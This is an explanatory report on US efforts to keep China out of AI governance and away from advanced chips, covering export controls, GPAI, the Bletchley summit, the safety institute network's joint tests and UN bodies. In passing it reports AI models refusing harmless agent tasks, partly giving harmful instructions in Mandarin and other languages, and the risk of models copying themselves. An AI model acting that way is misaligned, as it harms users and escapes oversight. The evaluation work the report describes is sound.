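# US efforts to keep China out of global AI governance and advanced AI technology, and the limits of those efforts

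## What it means to leave China out, and why Washington tries

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards, safety tests and international agreements that governments use to try to steer how artificial intelligence develops and who may use it. Since 2020 the United States has helped build several governance forums that leave China out. It has also restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and pressed other countries to choose American suppliers. Neither effort has shut China out completely. China still buys some American technology, it founded its own intergovernmental AI body in Shanghai in July 2026, and many governments keep working ties with both powers.

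Leaving China out can mean keeping it out of the bodies and agreements that set norms, standards or tests for AI (*exclusion from rule-making*), or denying it chips, chip-making tools, computing services or AI models (*exclusion from technology*). A government can do either without the other.

Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, but still faces US chip restrictions. It signed the coalition's founding declaration in December 2025, and VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists it among the signatories of the coalition's San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. The day after that signing, the US Commerce Department filed a rule that requires exporters to get a licence before they send advanced AI chips to Singapore, unless the buyer belongs to a US-headquartered company. This is milder than a ban.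 According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, the department cited the risk of diversion, meaning that chips sold to one country end up in another.

China, by contrast, is not a member of Pax Silica, yet on 8 December 2025, the month the coalition launched, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it H200 chips in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department followed on 15 January 2026 with a rule that has officials review such sales case by case instead of presuming they should be denied.

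### Why chips can be withheld at all

A government can do little to hold back a published paper or a program that anyone can download, but it can restrict advanced AI chips more easily because so few companies can make them.

*What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, describes how the chips are made. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI chips, but most designers own no factories and send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. TSMC and the memory makers depend on specialised equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most complex item, the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine that etches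 the finest features onto silicon.

Epoch AI separately estimated that in 2025 the four largest American AI chip designers took over 90% of both the world's high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor dies. Memory and packaging were therefore the bottlenecks in AI chip production that year. A country that loses access to them gains little from extra processors, which helps explain why Washington put China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

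Most of these companies are not American, which makes this harder for Washington. TSMC is Taiwanese, ASML is Dutch, and two of the three memory makers are South Korean. The United States dominates chip design, but it could not cut China off just by restricting exports from its own territory. It needed either other governments to cooperate or a legal means of reaching factories abroad, and it has used both.

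Even so, the US position was strong in mid-2025. In *The Other AI Race* (2025), Marianne Lu and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, judged that only the United States could export advanced AI chips in large numbers. They attributed the low output and lower quality of China's chips to the controls on chip-making tools, and expected China to export its own chips once it could make them at scale. Huawei, which lost access to TSMC under the US controls, builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI estimates that Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

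### How a licence reaches a factory abroad

An export licence is the government permission a seller needs to ship a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences under the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a shipment needs one depends on how the regulations classify the item, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that it considers a security or foreign policy risk. Sellers need a licence to supply these organisations even with goods they could sell freely to others.

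When a sale needs a licence, the outcome depends largely on how officials review the application. Under a "presumption of denial" the seller should expect a refusal, and under a "presumption of approval" the seller should expect a licence. The January 2026 change to H200 sales kept the licence requirement but changed the odds of getting a licence. Reports that Washington has "restricted" or "allowed" a chip can obscure this distinction.

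Ordinary export law covers goods that leave the country. The *foreign direct product rule* extends American licensing to goods that foreigners make abroad with American know-how. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a "direct product" as the immediate product of using a technology or software.

A foreign chip can come under the rule in two ways. Its maker may have used listed technology or software that is already subject to US regulations, or the chip may come from a plant in which a "major component" is itself the product of listed US technology or software. A single essential machine, including testing equipment, counts as a major component. Suppose a company outside the United States designs an advanced AI chip, and a factory in Taiwan makes it on a production line with one essential testing machine that was produced with listed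 US software. The chip falls under US regulations even though it never enters the United States, and selling it to China requires a US licence.

In the November 2024 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the rule for advanced computing also depended on the destination. It applied if the seller knew that the chip was bound for one of a set of listed countries, or for a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese firm could not avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Brazil, for example. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule keeps a worldwide scope for advanced computing items. Many sales to friendly countries that fall under the regulations still need no licence or qualify for an exception.

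Washington first used this rule against a Chinese chip buyer in 2020. That year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS extended it to any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. In 2024 BIS widened the rule again to cover chip-making equipment and more chips, which brought South Korean firms operating in China under it. The Biden administration also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chip-making machines with the American ones.

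The rules leave gaps in whom and what they cover. The Entity List restricts only the parts of a firm that it names. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government and reportedly moved some research teams to Honor. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to licensing American technology. Much of the law also depends on what the seller knows, which the Congressional Research Service says limits a firm's liability for where its goods end up. A licence for a physical chip did not at first cover remote access, in which a customer rents time on chips in a data centre abroad. The rule of November 2026 is meant to close that gap.

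China's exclusion from technology has been partial throughout. In 2025 China could still get older-generation chip technology, some advanced chips and tools, open-source software, materials, and training for its staff. American sales of chip-making equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 but still totaled $4.2 billion in 2024, not counting sales through other markets.

### The reasons Washington gives

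The oldest stated reason is military. China pursues what American officials call military-civil fusion, a policy of turning commercial advances to military use, and the Congressional Research Service traces the controls to concern about this policy. Until 2020, BIS waived the licence requirement for sales of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) to Chinese military firms if the stated purpose was civilian. The rule of November 2026 reflects the same concern. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes text from the rule giving its purpose as stopping "certain foreign actors" from using US-based computing power against US security interests.

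Controls strict enough to address the military concern also restrict much of China's civilian industry. The chip that trains a weapons-targeting model can also train a chatbot, and the Congressional Research Service says that Chinese policy deliberately blurs which companies serve the army. Morrison Foerster says the controls are meant to limit Chinese companies' ability to build leading AI models for both military and civilian purposes.

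Here the military reason overlaps with a second one, which is to keep the American lead in chips and AI. US officials have openly sought to stay ahead, to slow China's development of rival capabilities, and to hinder its plan for a self-sufficient chip industry. China adopted that plan in 2014, well before the controls, although some in the Washington debate argue that the controls have since made it more urgent.

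The usual reason for excluding China from rule-making has been values. The Global Partnership on AI, a forum that the United States and other mostly democratic governments launched in June 2020, based its founding statement on human rights and shared democratic values. The worry is that standards China helps to write will tolerate surveillance and censorship. There is also a practical argument that broader bodies have less common ground to build on. For this reason, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, expect the deepest cooperation on AI among allies that already think alike. They make an exception for military AI, where they think no wider consensus is possible until the United States and China agree.

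Lu and Winter-Levy make a commercial version of the standards argument. They argue that if American companies build other countries' data centres, American technical standards will come with them, and Washington will have a say when those countries write rules on data security or model safety. These exports would also give Washington a better view of what others are developing and a way to deny adversaries access later.

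The newest prominent reason for excluding China is to protect supply chains. When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it spoke of reducing "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use it to apply pressure, and denied that the initiative aimed to isolate any one country. The San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, commits its signatories to coordinate against economic coercion and supply disruptions and to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". The text refers to "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's name since September 2026 for what others call AI.

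The declaration does not single out China, but the dependence it describes is real. China has answered American export controls with its own controls on rare earth magnets, gallium and germanium, which chip makers and other manufacturers need. In July 2025 BIS lifted licence requirements on chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms. That exchange is some evidence for the supply-chain reason, and it also suggests that American controls can be traded away in negotiations.

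Some of Washington's actions fit none of these reasons well. In August 2025 the administration approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. If the chip endangers national security, giving the government a share of the revenue does not make it safer. Former officials similarly objected, as Congress's researchers noted, that the United States had long refused to trade security controls for commercial concessions. Defenders of such sales answer that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, which is at least an argument about the technological lead.

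### Two administrations, two approaches

The Biden administration combined shared rules among like-minded states with increasingly tight chip controls. It pursued the shared rules through allied forums and a network of government AI safety institutes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates the first of the administration's major chip rules to 7 October 2022, and revisions followed. President Biden also restricted American investment in Chinese chips and in certain kinds of AI. The approach reached its fullest form in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen partner countries needed no licences, most others faced caps on the computing power they could import, and China, Russia and North Korea could expect refusal. The law firm Miller & Chevalier summarised the rule's aim as spreading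 AI to harmless users while keeping it from strategic competitors.

The second Trump administration announced in May 2025, after protests from industry and partner governments, that it would not enforce the rule. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 offered American hardware, models, software and standards as an export package to "countries that join America's AI alliance". A country that bought the package would also be adopting American standards. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Pax Silica, a coalition organised around minerals, factories and infrastructure, followed in December. It hardly addressed how AI models should behave.

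The break between the Biden and Trump administrations is clearer in global rule-making than in technology controls. The first Trump administration used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, and Biden's officials built on it. The rule of November 2026 formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but it introduces licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and, according to Holland & Knight, the United Arab Emirates. Two of those six had signed the San Francisco Declaration the same week. The administration has also talked to Beijing about the dangers of AI while building a coalition without it. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that in September 2026 the two governments discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, which was not yet working in mid-November.

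### Main events, 2020 to 2026

| Date | Event | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei | Technology |
| June 2020 | The United States and partners launch the Global Partnership on AI without China | Rule-making |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues its first broad controls on advanced AI chips for China | Technology |
| November 2024 | The United States hosts the first meeting of a network of AI safety institutes, without China | Rule-making |
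| 15 January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts countries into three tiers | Technology |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell H200 chips to China for a fee | Technology (loosened) |
| December 2025 | The United States and partners found Pax Silica | Both |
| July 2026 | China and partners found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai | Rule-making (China's reply) |
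| September 2026 | US and Chinese officials discuss an emergency channel for AI incidents | Rule-making (direct talks) |
| 15 November 2026 | Ten Pax Silica states sign the San Francisco Declaration | Both |
| 19 November 2026 | New BIS rule on remote access and on chips for six more countries takes effect | Technology |

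## Governance forums built without China

### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) was a project of the G7, seven large industrial democracies, and the United States was the last of them to join. White House officials feared that it would hurt American technology companies, although its recommendations would not be binding and it could not regulate private firms. According to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China’s influence* (2020), France's digital affairs minister, Cédric O, warned Washington that staying out would help China.

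In May 2020 the Trump administration accepted that argument. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties. In the agency's story, *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, he was particularly worried that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations. He meant the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms standards. Developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia tend to adopt its standards as policy, according to a summary of a Kratsios op-ed that the Hungarian government published. The op-ed also compared GPAI to earlier American-led efforts to contain China's influence over 5G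 networks. Kratsios conceded that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements, the South China Morning Post reported, but he considered GPAI an important check on China.

Fourteen countries and the European Union founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) on 15 June 2020. The countries were the G7 members, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. Their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) referred to democratic values as set out in a 2019 recommendation on AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies. Experts would work in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. The founders said they looked forward to working with other interested countries.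 No clause barred China, but the reference to democratic values made its membership unlikely.

China's absence was probably not needed to get those values into the text. In June 2019, G20 ministers, including China's, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, under which developers should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. China had therefore already accepted much the same language in another non-binding document.

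GPAI was also poorly suited to solving the problem Kratsios described. It ran research projects and wrote reports, while the standards he worried about were being negotiated at the ITU, where China remained a full member. GPAI's members could share their views before ITU meetings, but they could not keep a Chinese proposal off the agenda. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's own AI work into a single partnership of 44 countries. China does not belong to the OECD, so its absence is now built into the partnership's structure.

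### Two texts in one week

In 2023 the G7 moved from setting principles for AI to guiding how companies develop it. At their May summit in Hiroshima, six months after ChatGPT's release, the leaders opened talks on generative AI that became known as the Hiroshima process. On 30 October they published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems.

The code has eleven points. Developers should test their systems before and after release for serious dangers, such as helping people make biological or nuclear weapons, enabling cyberattacks, or copying themselves. They should publish what each system can do and where it is unsafe to use, share information about incidents, guard their models against theft, and label AI-generated content. Other points cover risk policies, safety research, technical standards, personal data and copyright. The G7 also asked developers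 not to build systems that undermine democratic values.

Companies that ignore the code face no penalty under it, and Kerry and colleagues class such codes as "soft law". Japan found many supporters for it outside the G7, and in May 2024 it launched a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions, including Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The OECD then drew up a questionnaire in which developers describe how they apply the code. About twenty organisations answered in the first round in 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. China did not join the Friends Group, whose members mostly import advanced AI. No leading Chinese developer took part in the first round, although Chinese companies are the closest competitors to the American ones.

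Britain invited China to the international AI safety summit it opened at Bletchley Park two days after the G7 published its code. Some in the governing Conservative Party objected. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, asking him to withdraw the invitation and arguing that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security. Sunak told critics that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

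China sent a vice-minister of science and technology to the summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration, together with the United States, the EU and 26 other countries. The signatories acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models (Singer, Elmgren and Guest 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). They agreed to study these risks together, while accepting that national policies would differ. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but gave them no guidance comparable to the G7's eleven points.

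That difference can't be attributed to China just because the two texts came out in the same week and China negotiated only one of them. Britain needed the agreement of 28 countries, including India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, and any of them could have resisted detailed demands on companies. The G7 had also spent five months on its code. The Bletchley Declaration mentions human rights but not democracy, which may reflect China's presence. However, the 2019 G20 text shows that China does not always insist on such omissions. China's presence did not stop the other governments from using strong language about the gravest dangers.

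Britain in effect included China in the summit's general declaration but kept it out of the more practical arrangement on testing. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and AI companies, which agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. Ten countries and the EU took part.

The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of AI risks that Britain commissioned from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Singer and his co-authors list Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on its expert panel, other senior Chinese scientists among its advisers, and a member of a Beijing safety organisation on its writing team. None of them had power over American companies or access to unreleased American models.

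### The network of AI safety institutes

At Bletchley the United States and Britain each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Other governments followed, and in November 2024 the Biden administration brought the institutes together in San Francisco to launch a joint network. Its founders were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. All but Kenya had been in the smaller group that met on the second day at Bletchley. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set itself four tasks in its mission statement: research, common testing methods, shared guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries "in all regions of the world".

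Two months earlier, ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco* (2024) had called China the biggest AI power missing from the list. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said then that officials were still working out which scientists might come, and that every country should agree to prevent the use of AI for bioterrorism or in nuclear weapons. One practical obstacle to Chinese membership was that China had no national AI safety institute at the time.

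The joint tests are the network's most concrete product. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta that anyone can download. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AISI, 2024) reports that Singapore scored the model at 89.9% on a set of school mathematics problems and the United States at 96.4%, although both teams had shown it the same worked examples. The teams compared their code and the model's full answers, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how much text it let the model write. After Singapore corrected for this, its score rose to 96.2%.

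Three friendly governments got results more than five points apart on school arithmetic, so rival governments under an agreement to limit AI could easily reach different verdicts on whether a model is dangerous, and each would have reason to distrust the other's method. The three teams found the cause of their disagreement only because they shared their code and logs, and China's absence ruled out that kind of cooperation with it.

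The second test, which Singapore led, asked whether models' safeguards hold up in different languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two downloadable models, one French and one American, in ten languages (Vij, Chua et al., 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Safeguards outside English were slightly weaker, generally within 10 to 15% of the English results. In Mandarin and several other languages, a model would sometimes begin with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions anyway. No Chinese institute took part, but Singapore ran the Mandarin tests and Australia repeated them independently, so the network could test safeguards in Mandarin without China.

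The third test covered AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that human reviewers judged one model's behaviour acceptable in about 46% of tasks and the other's in about 23%, far below the rates in the earlier conversation test. These figures understate how safe the agents were, because the reviewers also failed agents for refusing harmless tasks and, in some cases, for being unable to complete them. The study also used other AI models as judges, which disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the language. The AI judges were usually too lenient, but for Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. In the cybersecurity tests, raising a setting that controls randomness made one model worse at hacking tasks but did not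 affect the other.

The United States hosted the network's launch but took part in neither the second nor the third joint test. It still had some influence, since the third test used a US government version of a hacking benchmark.

Very little of the network's work was secret. The institutes published their reports, and Chinese laboratories could download the models used in the first two tests. Joining the network would not have automatically given China access to unreleased models, which companies arranged separately with particular governments. For example, ABC News reported that OpenAI gave the American and British institutes early access to its o1 model in 2024.

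Exclusion denied China a say in the testing methods, though members did not have an equal say either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines every member's role in all three tests and finds that the institutes leading each test also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but public records do not show that Kenya or Canada ran a model. The study relies on published documents, which cannot show whether these members wanted a larger role. If China had joined on similar terms, it would have gained little control over how other countries measure danger. If it had led a test, it could have influenced the choice of harms, tasks and scoring, so exclusion protected the other members most by keeping China out of a leading role.

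Leaving China out mainly hinders the testing of Chinese models. The institutes can test a Chinese model without permission once its developer has released it for download, but they have no agreed way to request access before release, when the developer can still fix a fault or hold the model back. They also learn less about Chinese testing methods. Since 2023 China has required providers of generative AI to assess their systems, but Singer and his co-authors say that these assessments focus on politically sensitive content and that the quality of Chinese tests for catastrophic risks is sometimes unclear.

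In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and its stated aim became better measurement. The UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) confirmed the change and named Britain as coordinator. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, on topics such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance builds on a document from NIST, the American standards agency. This is a modest example of American standards spreading through a coalition, although the guidance is not binding.

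Joint testing has slowed. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues counted only three published exercises. Only the Singaporean and South Korean institutes carried out a follow-up on how agents leak data while doing routine office tasks, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

### China's own institute

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China presented a counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). China also signed the summit's final statement, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) quotes the association's description of its purpose as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration with AI security research institutions around the world".

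CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, among them Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. It does not appear to test models itself, though several of its members do. Singer and his co-authors suggest that this structure spared the government from choosing among groups in Beijing and Shanghai that had been competing to become the national institute. CnAISDA's legal relationship to the government is unclear, but its leaders have credibly claimed official backing.

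They trace the idea back to Bletchley, where Chinese officials and scientists saw the first institutes announced. If they are right, the invitation's main effect was a change inside China, which partly supports Sunak's side of the argument. The evidence is only partial because some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and a government advisory body had called in 2021 for AI to remain under human control. The same authors think Beijing backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted a place in international discussions. If so, China's interest in the association depends partly on whether foreign institutes will talk to it.

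Seventeen Chinese companies also endorsed a set of safety commitments around the time of the Paris summit, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI. In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted the first plenary on AI safety at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. The head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The G7's code includes similar dangers, and Raimondo had named two of them as risks on which every country should agree. When the network met in Seoul a year later, it still had only its ten founding members.

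## The United Nations and the military AI talks

The governments that wrote the G7 code and founded GPAI could choose who joined them, but they cannot do so at the United Nations. Each of its 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can expel a member only if the Security Council recommends it, and China could veto its own expulsion because it is a permanent member of the Council.

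The Assembly's procedure also gives a single opponent little power, even the United States. Most texts pass by consensus, meaning that no government asks for a vote. Any government may ask for one, but a majority then decides. In 2024 the Biden administration worked within these limits and led the Assembly's first resolution on AI. From September 2025 the second Trump administration opposed the UN's work on AI governance outright, and hardly any other government joined it.

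### Two resolutions in 2024

On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted the American text, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, without a vote. According to PBS's *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is* (2024), 123 countries co-sponsored it. Morning Star reported that China was one of them. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note in the American Journal of International Law, traces the phrase to President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023.

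In the resolution, the Assembly called on governments to respect human rights at every stage of an AI system's life and to regulate AI at home so that they find dangers before systems are released. It also asked them to help developing countries with infrastructure, training, funding and technology transfer. The resolution created no rules or new body and started no treaty negotiations. It did not cover military uses of AI.

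China's resolution followed on 1 July 2024. It had more than 140 sponsors and the support of the United States, so it too passed without a vote. It urged wealthy countries to close the gap with poorer ones and give them equal opportunities to use AI (Fortune, 2024). China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary. He said the American one was "more general", while China's dealt with capacity-building, meaning the training, equipment and institutions a country needs to develop and govern AI for itself.

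The American text already covered capacity-building, but China devoted a whole resolution to it, which suited an Assembly where most members are developing countries. The difference in sponsors is weak evidence that governments preferred China's approach, because they risk almost nothing by sponsoring a non-binding text and each power backed the other's resolution.

### A scientific panel and a yearly dialogue

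In September 2024 a UN advisory body proposed a scientific panel on AI, modelled on the bodies that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy dialogue. That month, world leaders committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology. Spain and Costa Rica then led the negotiations on the details, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025.

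The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They publish one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or employer. Neither China nor the United States can therefore hold more than two seats, regardless of its share of AI research.

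The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups attend. The main product of each session is a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Like the 2024 resolution, the panel and the Dialogue exclude military AI.

The Trump administration let this resolution pass, though it was willing to vote alone that morning. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that the US delegate demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it.

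The American position hardened four weeks later. On 24 September Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Resolution 79/325 had given neither new body control over anything. In *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, Laura Caroli and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interpreted the speech as a sign that the United States was sceptical of voluntary agreements too. The United States did not attend the UN's launch of the Dialogue on 25 September, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

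Caroli and Mande trace the position to the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan describes many international efforts as prone to "burdensome regulations", cultural agendas at odds with American values, and Chinese influence. Kratsios also dismissed worry about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, as an "ideological fixation". The plan lists countering China in international governance bodies as a goal. Washington might have pursued that goal by leading those bodies, but Caroli and Mande think the speech showed a resolve to shrink the bodies' role.

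Other parts of the administration were less absolute. President Trump said at the same General Assembly that he hoped the UN could "play a constructive role" on AI. The State Department told NBC News that it would "vigorously advocate" in international bodies for approaches that counter authoritarian influence (NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). The State Department's statement is hard to reconcile with staying away from the launch.

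China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, condemned "high fences around a small yard" in the Security Council debate, a clear reference to American export controls. He wanted countries to set AI norms and standards by international consensus, which would reduce American influence over those rules.

### The vote on the panel

When the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay cast the two votes against.

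Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. Another 72 members cast no vote, so the 117 votes in favour came from about three-fifths of the membership. Even so, American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia, according to an Associated Press report carried by WIND.

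Eight days later, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios repeated that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

### What Geneva produced

The first full session of the Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. This time the United States came, though not at a senior level. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), it sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Richardson (2026), who attended, reports in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* that Strickland also argued that companies often understand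 AI development better than governments and should help shape standards.

China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. He also defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Countries that faced American chip licences could easily see that he meant the United States.

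The most substantial product of the session was the panel's first report, which Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa presented as co-chairs. The report estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It warns that the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

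The Dialogue itself produced less of substance. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of "emerging convergence" that the Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, found. They are that AI holds promise if countries build capacity as well as gain access; that gaps in computing power, data and skills persist; that governments must protect human rights, and children in particular; and that no government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to convene those who must govern it. Probably no government would need to change its conduct to comply with any of this.

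Participants disagreed about priorities. In more than 1,500 written submissions made during the six months before the session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China has therefore been pressing the issue that governments care about most.

### Military AI

Because the new UN bodies cannot discuss military AI, most of the work on it has taken place elsewhere. The United States alone drafted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023. Its non-binding principles cover matters such as testing, legal review and the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. By October 2024, 54 countries had backed it.

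China has not endorsed the Political Declaration. The United States did not exclude China, since any state may sign, but Beijing was never likely to endorse a text that its main rival had written alone. China's general preference for the UN as the forum for AI governance probably also counted against endorsement. China does not seem to have objected to international texts on military AI as such, because the same month it signed a different one that the United States also signed.

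That text came from a summit in The Hague, the first in a series called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea have been its main sponsors, and each summit has ended with a voluntary document.

| Text | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 by October 2024 | Yes | No |
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
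| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, later 45 | No | No |

The figures for The Hague and Seoul come from RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. A Reuters report on the third summit describes the first two together and excludes China from both, but the "blueprint" it mentions was only the Seoul text.

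China did accept a limit two months after its refusal in Seoul, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

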